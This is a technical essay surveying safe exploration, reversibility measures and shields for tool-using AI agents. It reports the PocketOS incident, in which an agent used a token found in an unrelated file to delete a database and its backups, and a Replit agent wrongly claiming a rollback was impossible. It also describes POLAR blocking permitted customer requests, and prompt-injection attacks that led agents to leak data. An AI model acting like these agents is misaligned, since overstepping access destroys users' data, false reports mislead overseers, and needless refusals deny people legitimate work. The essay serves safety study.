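Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. An efficient method that worked in every case would therefore also give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an exploration problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the puzzle is whether some combination of truth values makes every clause true. In the exploration problem, the way home has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three doors. Whether a door opens depends on one of the variables, and the agent considers all combinations of truth values equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one combination opens a door at every stage, which means the formula has a solution.

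A recovery procedure in software could have the same structure. It might have dozens of steps with several options at each, all depending on the same few unknown facts, such as whether somebody turned on logging or what the agent's account is allowed to do. The sync_records example has only one call and one restore, so its calculation fits on one line.

For larger problems, Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on the probability of getting home. They use the average environment after all, but add a negative correction for each action whose outcome depends on which environment is the real one:

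σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P − E_β[P])].

The sum runs over the possible next states, and P is the probability of moving to each, which varies between environments. If an action is certain to succeed in some environments and certain to fail in the rest, and succeeds with probability p overall, the correction is −2p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent is sure of the outcome and −0.5 when p = 0.5. The corrected figure is provably never higher than the true probability, so any policy that passes is δ-safe, though some δ-safe policies will fail.

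The agent can then plan in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy from every state. It can then use linear programming to solve a constrained MDP for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the lower bound at δ or above. It repeats both steps after every move, because each observation changes its belief.

For the undo function that always or never works, the 0.5 average chance of success and the −0.5 correction cancel out, so the lower bound is zero however many times the agent retries. The true chance is 0.5. If this undo function is the only way to restore the customer table, the bound for calling sync_records is 0.98 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.94 (assuming recall comes after the call). The true figure is 0.99, so at δ = 0.98 the practical method rejects a call that the definition permits. The method overstates the chance of failure about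 sixfold in this case, compared with twofold in one of the paper's own examples.

The published algorithm is also more lenient because it makes the agent's current state the new home state each time the agent replans. Suppose fifty calls each carry an independent 2% risk of permanent damage. Each call could pass the exact condition at δ = 0.98, but the chance of avoiding permanent damage across all fifty would be only about 36%. And once a call has overwritten the customer table, the algorithm would adopt a state with that damage as home. An agent responsible for the whole job would need to keep the original home state, or at least track the risk it has already taken.

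### The simulated Mars rover

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. Its initial belief about the terrain came from height measurements taken from orbit, and it could measure nearby heights more accurately as it went. The exploration bonus rewarded it for reducing its uncertainty about the heights. Its score was the reduction in that uncertainty over 15,000 steps, measured by the entropy of its map.

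| Safety level δ | Reduction in map entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

Loosening the constraint let the rover accept more doubtful slopes and learn more, but the rover with no constraint did worst because it soon got stuck in a crater with little left to explore. A constraint based on the plain average environment did as badly as no constraint, even at δ = 0.98, so the third counter-example matters in practice. Safety constraints also increased the area explored in randomly generated grid worlds. Each step took about 6 seconds to compute at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for the unconstrained rover.

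Whether a safety constraint helps an agent explore depends on who suffers from the agent's mistakes. A rover stuck in a crater can no longer explore, but a language-model agent that overwrites a customer table can go on calling tools as before. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes such an agent's context, which one can always roll back by truncating it, from its effects on the outside world, which one can only partly roll back. A return constraint would probably reduce this agent's exploration, so the case for it has to rest on preventing harm to other people.

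The rover could also see slopes before it drove onto them. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this ability to learn about an action before taking it critical for safety, and later methods depend on it even more. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states known to be safe and extends it to neighbouring states, visiting only those it has certified as safe and can leave again. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* presents a faster method of the same kind. On Martian terrain and artificial grids, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method, with no safety violations.

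That method requires the agent to know where each action leads, and safety to change only gradually between neighboring states, at a known maximum rate. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) relaxes the first requirement by allowing random outcomes, and certifies only states from which the agent can still return despite them. Unknown tools fit neither assumption well. The agent doesn't know what calling sync_records will do. Similar tools also need not be similarly safe, since a single argument that sets the direction of the sync could make the difference between a harmless copy and an overwritten table.

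### A home state that other people change

Unlike the rover on Mars, an agent working on a customer table shares its environment with other users. Suppose the agent starts at nine in the morning and colleagues add 300 records by noon. If the home state is the table as it was at nine, returning to it erases their work, which is the kind of loss the agent should avoid.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, measured how often this goes wrong when agents modify their own settings and tools. In 300 tasks, they made one change, then a legitimate second one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot wiped out the second change every time. Restoring only the parts that the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when it was in the same structure. An agent faces this harder case when colleagues edit the same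 customer table.

Penalizing an agent for losing access to a fixed home state can also give it an incentive to interfere with others. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state. An agent penalized for this takes the sushi off the belt, even though it could reach its own goal just as quickly without interfering. The equivalent for a database agent would be to lock the table so that nobody else can change it. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state could never make an omelette, even if someone wanted one. The same rule would prevent an agent from sending an invoice.

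To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step. For sync_records, home would be the table as it would be now had the agent never made the call, including the 300 new records. This seems the right target, but reaching it requires knowing which changes the call caused. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording what every task reads and writes, so that a recovery can discard the bad writes and whatever depended on them but keep the rest. The method is designed mainly for coding agents, which can use version control. The paper notes that fields such as supply chains and scheduling have no equivalent, and that people there see the effects of an action immediately.

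How long the return takes matters too. The δ-safety condition counts any eventual return as a success, even one that takes a month. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version with a deadline, which suits a shared table better, because people keep using the wrong records until someone fixes them, and restoring the table doesn't undo what they did in the meantime, such as sending a letter to an old address.

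A restore may also recover only part of the earlier state. Replit warns that restoring a database leaves the app's code unchanged, so a customer who wants both from the same moment has to roll back the code separately and republish the app.

### Who supplies the belief

The probability of getting back from a call to sync_records is 1 − p(1 − r), where p is the probability that the tool is destructive and r is the probability that a restore works. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.5, the probability of getting back is 0.99. If p were 0.05, it would be 0.975, and a safety level of 0.98 would forbid the call. The proofs take the agent's belief as given and guarantee nothing if that belief is badly wrong.

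The rover's belief came from orbital instruments that were accurate to about a quarter of a metre and independent of the rover's own judgement. A language-model agent often has only its own guess. Replit's agent was too pessimistic about r when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The PocketOS agent may have been too optimistic about p, and its call also reduced r by deleting backups along with the database. Other agents make even a good estimate go out of date. As Baumann and colleagues point out, when several agents learn at once, each sees an environment that keeps changing, even if the rules stay the same.

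Alternatively, a person can write the belief down in advance. In POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system, a person records how each state-changing tool can be reversed and how confident they are about it. Before such a call, the program looks for a complete sequence of steps to undo it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. This is close to requiring a return policy before exploring. But the score is not the probability of getting back. Two steps that each work 90% of the time get a score of 0.9, although both will work only 81% of the time if they are independent. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed."

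In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, POLAR raised average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. Task reward measures completed work and not the harm that blocking prevented, so the results mainly show how much the caution interfered with the work. POLAR has little information about an unknown tool. If nobody has recorded how to reverse sync_records, POLAR blocks the call, but only if somebody has identified it as a tool that changes something.

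There may often be no way back to record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds the ability to undo outside effects rarer still. If r is zero, the probability of getting home is 1 − p, so a safety level of 0.98 limits the chance of an overwrite to 2%.

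## What it takes to reverse a tool call

The chance of returning to the earlier state after a call to sync_records depends on r, the probability that a restore works, which we have so far taken as given. In practice, r depends on what somebody saved before the call, what the agent has permission to write, and who has already seen the result.

### Undoing, compensating and repeating

A tool call is reversible if the agent can undo it with the authority and records it already has. *Revisable by Design* expresses this as an equation in which a call a, followed by another call a⁻¹, returns the world to its earlier state. Its examples are creating and then deleting a file, and setting and then unsetting a flag. Both depend on the starting state. If the flag was already set, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it afterwards leaves it different from how it started. Deleting a file undoes its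 creation, but undoing a deletion requires a saved copy of the contents. The agent therefore needs to know the earlier state as well as which tool reverses the call.

Reversible calls can still do harm. An agent that locks a clinic's staff out of the booking system for ten minutes can restore every permission exactly, but patients will already have waited. Many irreversible calls, such as sending a customer an invoice they expect, are harmless.

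Compensation makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. The agent might send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a booking and pay the fee. The idea comes from 1980s database research, where a *saga* is a long transaction divided into steps, each with its own compensating step. Somebody has to decide whether the result is acceptable, because a fee that one company would ignore might matter a lot to another. *Revisable by Design* also argues that once an agent has made a compensable call that conflicts with what the user now wants, a better planner or model cannot avoid the loss. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that developers have to change the tools to reduce the loss, for example by adding a way to cancel.

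Repeatability is separate from reversibility. A call is *idempotent* if making it twice has the same effect as making it once, which is useful when a connection drops and the agent can't tell whether the call went through. Deleting a record is idempotent, and so is a destructive sync_records if nobody enters anything between the two calls, because the first call has already done all the damage. Adding a comment isn't idempotent, but the agent can easily delete the extra comment. *Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for calls that change nothing, such as reading a file. Those calls are idempotent, but the usage invites confusion because many destructive calls are too.

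### Learning a way back

Reinforcement learning has several ways to estimate whether an agent can undo an action. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained simulated robots to follow two policies. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns the environment to where it started. The reset policy earns reward for reaching states that resemble the starting ones, and learns to predict how much of this reward it will earn after any given action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failure earns 0, this prediction estimates the probability that the reset will succeed.

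Before each forward action, the program checks this prediction. If it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and runs the reset policy. If the reset policy fails too many times in a row, a person has to step in, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. The reset policy serves the same purpose as the return policy in δ-safe exploration, but the agent learns the reset policy by practice instead of computing it from a belief about the environment.

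In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated puck-pushing robot eventually earned as much reward as one trained in the standard way, with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, probably because it spent less time waiting at the bottom.

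The predictions are least reliable for states the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train a group of networks from different random starting points and can cancel an action if any of them predicts a poor chance of resetting. In the grid world, this cautious rule kept the agent from solving the task at higher thresholds. The researchers also concede that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

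### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state where the agent took it. Computing this usually requires a lot of planning, so they estimate it from recorded runs. If the recordings show a door going from open to closed and also from closed to open, the agent can probably undo both changes. If a vase always appears whole before it appears broken, the agent probably can't undo the break. They train a network to predict which of two shuffled observations came first, using their order in the recordings as the label.

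Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′. Let φ̄ be the probability that s comes later than s′, in runs of the agent's present policy that contain both. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ_π / 2,

where φ_π is the probability that this policy returns to s after taking the action. If φ̄ is 0.01, the policy returns at most 2% of the time.

This shows only that the agent doesn't go back, perhaps because it never tries. To show that no policy could undo an action, the agent must take each action with at least some probability ρ in every state. If it can undo an action within K steps, then φ̄ ≥ ρᴷ/2. An epsilon-greedy agent with twenty tools and ε = 0.1 has ρ = 0.005. To conclude that it can't undo a call within three steps, φ̄ would have to be below about 6 in 100 million, which no realistic set of logs could establish. In practice, the method relies on varied behaviour and a manually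 chosen threshold.

Penalizing or rejecting actions that are hard to reverse has worked well in games. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one careless push can make a level impossible, and undoing even a reversible push can take 17 moves. An agent with a penalty for hard-to-reverse moves learned faster than one without it and consistently solved all 1,000 levels. In another test, an agent had to cross a lawn with a stone path, and any grass it stepped on turned brown. A version that rejected irreversible actions reached the goal without damaging any grass throughout training. But its estimates of which actions were reversible came from recorded runs of a random agent that had walked on the grass of the same kind of lawn.

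*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only observations within a fixed number of steps, which misses longer ways to undo an action, and for using one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate from the agent's own experience and adds an explicit rollback step. Neither version would work well on office software, where events often follow a certain order out of habit. Help-desk tickets nearly always go from open to closed, so a network trained on a company's logs might rate closing a ticket as irreversible even if one click would reopen it.

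### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, takes the size of the loss into account. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. The penalty for being in state s_t is

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| states, and s′_t is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing at its last step. The penalty therefore measures how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to reach other states. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, so with a suitable β it can still do something irreversible if the reward is high enough.

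Penalizing an agent for differences between the present state and a world in which it had never acted would give it an incentive to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward the agent puts it back on the belt. A database agent with the same penalty might cancel a scheduled deletion, as asked, and then schedule it again.

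In one test of side-effect penalties, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushed, it couldn't return to the exact starting state, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. A penalty for being unable to return was at its maximum either way, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed the box in a corner. With a relative reachability penalty, it took the longer route, because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach.

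The measure levels off quickly, though. Suppose a table has 1,000 records and the agent can permanently lose any of them. If every state counts equally and the number of steps doesn't matter, losing one record gives a penalty of 0.5, because the half of all states in which that record exists become unreachable. The penalty is 0.75 for two records and 0.999 for ten, so losing the other 990 adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance, which could correct this if somebody supplied suitable weights.

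Their program computes reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds, and uses a simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It starts by assuming that no state leads to any other, then learns which states are reachable by observing the agent's moves. Under that initial assumption, any untried call that changes something gets the same penalty, 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, whether the call corrects a typo or erases the table.

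All three measures depend on experience, so they give little guidance on a first call to sync_records. The reset policy's prediction would be close to arbitrary, and there would be no recorded runs to put in order. The experience could come, for example, from a similar tool or from the logs of another company with the same version, but somebody would still have had to make the first call and see what changed. Eysenbach and colleagues note a related difficulty for real robots, which must infer from noisy sensors whether a reset worked. An agent that receives only "sync complete" has even less information.

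### Five classes of tool call

People who know a tool can write down in advance what it would take to undo its calls. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes Reversibility Classes, a scheme that sorts calls into five levels.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving a commit in the version-control system Git |
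| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing the changes queued for the next Git commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | Running a write query on a database |

A call is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of who changed what may supply the record, but the agent may still lack permission to restore anything.

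The program puts a tool in R4 if it doesn't recognise the tool and no trusted label covers it, so sync_records would be in the same class as a tool that publishes confidential files. This seems about right for the running example, where asking the owner is far better on average than calling the tool straight away. If someone found out that the tool overwrites the table, it would be R3 if an administrator had to restore a backup and R4 if there were no backups.

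With AI help, Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. They considered only 49 of the 203 tools that have some effect to be restorable or compensable. These are draft judgements about a selection of tools, so they don't show how often deployed agents take irreversible actions.

They also compared the registry with the tools' own MCP annotations, translating each set of annotations into a class. For example, a read-only tool became R0 and a destructive one that stays within a closed system became R3. The classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. In 20 cases the annotations would have let a call through without approval where the registry required it, and in 41 cases the annotations would have required approval where the registry did not. Ten tools with read-only annotations were R4 in the registry. Some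 differences were inevitable because MCP has no annotation for a compensable action.

The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, and gave 148 a rating. Of these, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. In the two extreme classes, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 rated tools kept their class, but only 17 of 80 did in the middle three. Just one of the 31 tools in R1 stayed there. Waghmare and Sufi say that the 75 matches measure neither accuracy nor independent agreement, since the reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions. Still, the review raises the most doubt about the most important judgement, which is whether an agent can undo a change it makes.

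### Searching for an inverse

POLAR, the program from Kang and colleagues that blocks a change unless it finds a good enough way to reverse it, also relies on information that people write down. For each tool, a person records whether it has an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensation, or whether it uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system.

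An exact inverse scores w, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the person's confidence in it. A conditional inverse scores w if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A compensation scores w(1 − l), where l measures the loss involved, such as a cancellation fee. Tools that use something up or act outside the system score 0.

When the agent proposes several calls, POLAR works backwards from the latest, looking up a way to undo each. It checks the conditions against the actual database, not the model's account of it. The lowest-scoring step must then reach the 0.80 threshold. With w = 0.9, a compensation with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.81 and passes, but one with a loss of 0.15 scores 0.765 and fails. The threshold matters most for the airline tools. In one logged run, all the airline decisions where POLAR had some way to undo the calls scored at least 0.50, but only 37% of them reached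 0.80.

POLAR raised task reward in 8 combinations of model and company, 7 of which involved the four weaker agents. The strongest agent, Qwen3.5-27B, earned less reward with POLAR on all three sets of tasks, falling from 0.660 to 0.541 on the airline tasks.

Even the gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed everything from POLAR's records except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent presumably makes many changes it shouldn't, so blocking nearly all changes can raise its score.

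On the retail tasks, POLAR most often refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. There is good reason to check that somebody wants an irreversible call before making it, but POLAR refused without checking. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, but their records were too inconsistent to report how well it worked.

### Messages, later edits and leaks

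Deleting a message that someone has read restores the mailbox, but the reader still knows what it said. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, and no backup can lower its class. Which classification is right depends largely on the content. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time almost completely, but does nothing for someone whose medical results went to a stranger. If the class is assigned to the tool rather than to each message, it has to be set for the worse case.

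Notifications are harder to classify. If a change to a record automatically emails ten people, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change by whether the agent can restore the record. They admit that the boundary between an incidental notification and a disclosure is unclear, which may explain some of the disagreement in the review. The learned measures have the same problem. If a designer's description of the state leaves out what other people know, all three would count deleting the message as a perfect return to the earlier state.

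Files raise the same problem as a shared table that colleagues keep editing. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, made a later edit like one a colleague might make, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In a similar test with Git, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

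In one database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its own action by dropping the table. This returned the database to its original state but deleted the other person's row. A safer undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent's call and, if so, leaves the decision to a person.

A call that only reads can be irreversible too. To fetch a web page, the agent sends an address to someone else's server, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address. Nothing in the company's database changes, but the agent can't take back the data it sent. A rule that allows all reads and requires approval for all writes would not prevent this.

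Waghmare and Sufi tested a stricter rule on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks through hidden instructions. Once the agent has read any data, their program classifies every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could identify the call that carried out a successful attack. Their program would have stopped to ask before all 29 calls, while a rule that asks before every write would have stopped before 18. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak rather than an ordinary read.

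The stricter rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack, only nine more than the simple rule, but both totals are high. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. The test can't show how users would have responded or what the agent would have done next. It also covers only one model, and Waghmare and Sufi leave out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to a particular call. They don't claim that the program reduces harm in practice.

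### When the undo route fails with the action

All these methods require that whatever is needed to undo a call still exists after the call. In the PocketOS deletion, it was nearly lost. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a credential problem on 24 April 2026, found an access token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume.

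The backups were in the same volume as the live database. Information Age reports that Crane, the company's founder, hadn't known this, and that the newest other backup he could find was three months old. Bookings and customer sign-ups since then seemed lost. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane described 30 hours of disruption. The data came back only after he reached Railway's chief executive, whose team restored it within 30 minutes.

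Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once and could not be undone. It also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate backups at another site for disasters such as a data centre failure.

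In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website, and quoted the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A person who had once undone a deletion on the website could easily have assumed that an agent could undo one too.

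Under Reversibility Classes, the PocketOS deletion turned out to be R3, because a full record existed but PocketOS couldn't restore the data from it without Railway's staff. With only the information Crane had at first, the deletion would have looked like R4. The agent couldn't have reversed it, since it had no access to the disaster backups and apparently didn't know they existed.

The case also shows that r should be the probability that a restore works *after the destructive call*, which can be much lower than on an ordinary day. Suppose restores work 95% of the time in routine tests, but there is a 50% chance that a destructive sync_records would delete the backups too. Then r is 0.475, not 0.95. With p = 0.02, the probability of getting back falls from 0.999 to 0.9895, which is no longer enough for a safety level of 0.995. Routine tests can't reveal this because they are run without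 deleting anything first.

Railway has since extended the same 48-hour window to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now delays deleting backups too. *Revisable by Design* recommends this kind of change to the tools, which helps every agent that uses them, including those that never read the documentation.

Testing a restore in advance can itself delete backups. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer ones. Railway holds the restore for review and keeps the previous volume, but an agent that restored Monday's backup to test it would lose the backups from Tuesday and Wednesday.

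## Shields that block unsafe calls

POLAR is a simple shield that blocks a change unless it finds a recorded way to undo it. Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave as specified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning so that an agent could explore freely within limits it provably never crosses.

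### A game against the environment

Building a shield requires two things. The first is a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The specification requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, "the customer table is never lost" is a safety specification, but "every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because at any moment the answer may still come.

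The second is an abstraction, a finite model of the environment. It can leave out almost everything irrelevant to safety, but it has to be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. It specifies only what is possible, without probabilities.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the learner can discover this, so the abstraction omits it.

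A program then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. On each turn the environment chooses what happens, such as how much water flows, and the agent's side chooses an action. The agent's side loses as soon as a run breaks the specification. The *winning region* is the set of states from which it can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To find the region, the program starts with every state in which the specification hasn't been broken and deletes those where every available action might lead outside the set. Each deletion may make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to delete.

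The shield allows an action only if it is sure to lead to another state in the winning region. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the water is above 93 litres. At 94 litres nothing is wrong yet, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. Some water would probably flow out in that time, but this isn't guaranteed.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimum interference*, which means that the shield forbids an action only if no shield based on the same abstraction could allow it and still guarantee safety. For any forbidden action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does next.

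The shield therefore forbids more actions when less is known about the environment, because the abstraction has to include more possible behaviors. The guarantee also fails if the environment does something the abstraction leaves out. The construction counts such a case as a win for the agent's side, so the shield does not guard against it.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield waits for the agent to choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe, either with any safe action or with the next safe one in the agent's ranking. A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent with this kind of shield. In both, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield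 has to stay in place after training.

For a language-model agent, a preemptive shield would remove sync_records from the available tools at that step. A post-posed shield would intercept the call. If it silently replaced the call with a different one, the agent might continue as if the records were in sync. The systems described below instead give the model the reason they blocked a call, or make it generate another.

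### A customer table with three states

Suppose the customer table can be intact, altered with a good backup, or lost. It starts intact, and the specification is that it is never lost. The agent can call sync_records, restore the backup, or work by hand. Working by hand keeps the table intact, so the intact state is always in the winning region.

Whether the shield can also allow sync_records depends on what the abstraction includes. The description "Syncs records." is so thin that the only conservative model is one where the call may do anything its credentials allow, such as deleting the table and its backups. In that model, the environment can move straight to the lost state after the call, so the shield forbids it. The shield would forbid the call even if the risk were one in a million instead of the 2% the agent estimates.

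Now suppose the credentials reach only the customer table and the backup is stored elsewhere. The worst the call can do is alter the table. The shield allows the call only if the altered state is in the winning region, which requires a restore that is sure to work. If nobody has tested the backup, the restore might fail, so the program removes the altered state from the region and the shield blocks the call. If somebody has restored the backup into a separate copy and checked it, the altered state stays in the region and the agent may call the tool.

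| Backup | What the credentials reach | Worst case after the call | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The table | Table lost at once | Forbid |
| Tested | The table and the backup | Table and backup lost at once | Forbid |
| Untested | Only the table | Table altered, then lost if the restore fails | Forbid |
| Tested | Only the table | Table altered, then restored | Allow |

A tested restore can still fail, so someone has to decide that the remaining risk is small enough to ignore. The backup also has to include whatever colleagues enter up to the moment of the call. If backups expire after seven days, the shield must make the agent restore an altered table before then, much as the tank's shield opens the valve before the water runs out. To detect that a table has changed, the shield would have to compare it with the backup after each call.

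The backup also changes which option is best. If restoring from it causes a loss of 50 in staff time and disruption, calling the tool is worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 50 = 38.2 on average, compared with 29.2 for asking the owner first. Calling remains the better choice as long as that loss is below 500.

### Relying on authority instead of the description

The agent has no more information about sync_records in the last row of the table than in the first. The shield can allow the call in the last row because the credentials limit what the call can do. For an unknown tool, a shield can therefore rely on limits on authority rather than the tool's description. A "read-only" label would also shrink the abstraction, but if the label is wrong, the shield doesn't protect against the write. A database that rejects writes to other tables does so regardless of the tool's label or code.

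What a tool can do depends on the credentials it runs with. A tool on a company server may have its own database account, so restricting the agent's account does not restrict the tool. A conservative model also has to include any credentials the agent might come across. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

These limits cover only the harms that someone has specified. If the specification also forbids leaks, the tool's network access must be restricted too, so that it has no way to send data out. Restoring a backup cannot undo a payment or an email, so the credentials must not permit those actions at all.

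### Turning a manual into rules

Recent shields for language-model agents mostly enforce a company's procedures rather than trying to model everything a tool could do. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a manual written for employees. In its example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not book flights shorter than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full.

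One language model translates the manual into temporal logic. The first rule becomes "no booking until a distance check", applied separately to each route, so that checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A second model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program applies the translated rules to the same runs and compares the results with the labels, and a third model settles the disagreements. An SMT solver, a program that can find values satisfying logical constraints, handles rules about arguments, such as the travel class.

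MENTOR then builds a game in which the environment chooses the outcome of each call. At every point in the game, it marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that would advance the task. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests a permitted call. It also prevents the agent from finishing until every required step is done or the number of calls reaches a limit. With open models, it can intervene earlier by setting to zero the probability of text that would complete an unsafe call.

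Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs. On MANTRA, a benchmark of tasks governed by manuals, adding a shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 55% to 64% and from 23% to 26%. On the banking tasks of a second benchmark, AgentOrca, the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0% to 76%. The measure is strict, but GPT-5.4 mini with a shield still failed at least once on 60% of retail tasks, so it is not yet dependable.

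The researchers left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring didn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-registration tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 agent's runs that were scored as successful registered a patient with details that didn't match what the agent had looked up. With the shield that sends its feedback as text, none of the successful runs did.

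The translation may be wrong, in which case the shield reliably enforces the wrong rules. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement between the rules and the sample runs is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof. They reply that human experts also find the task difficult, and they expect the method to improve as language models do. For now, the results depend heavily on which model does the translation. On one set of tasks, a shielded Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs 34% of the time with one model's translation and 68% of the time with another's.

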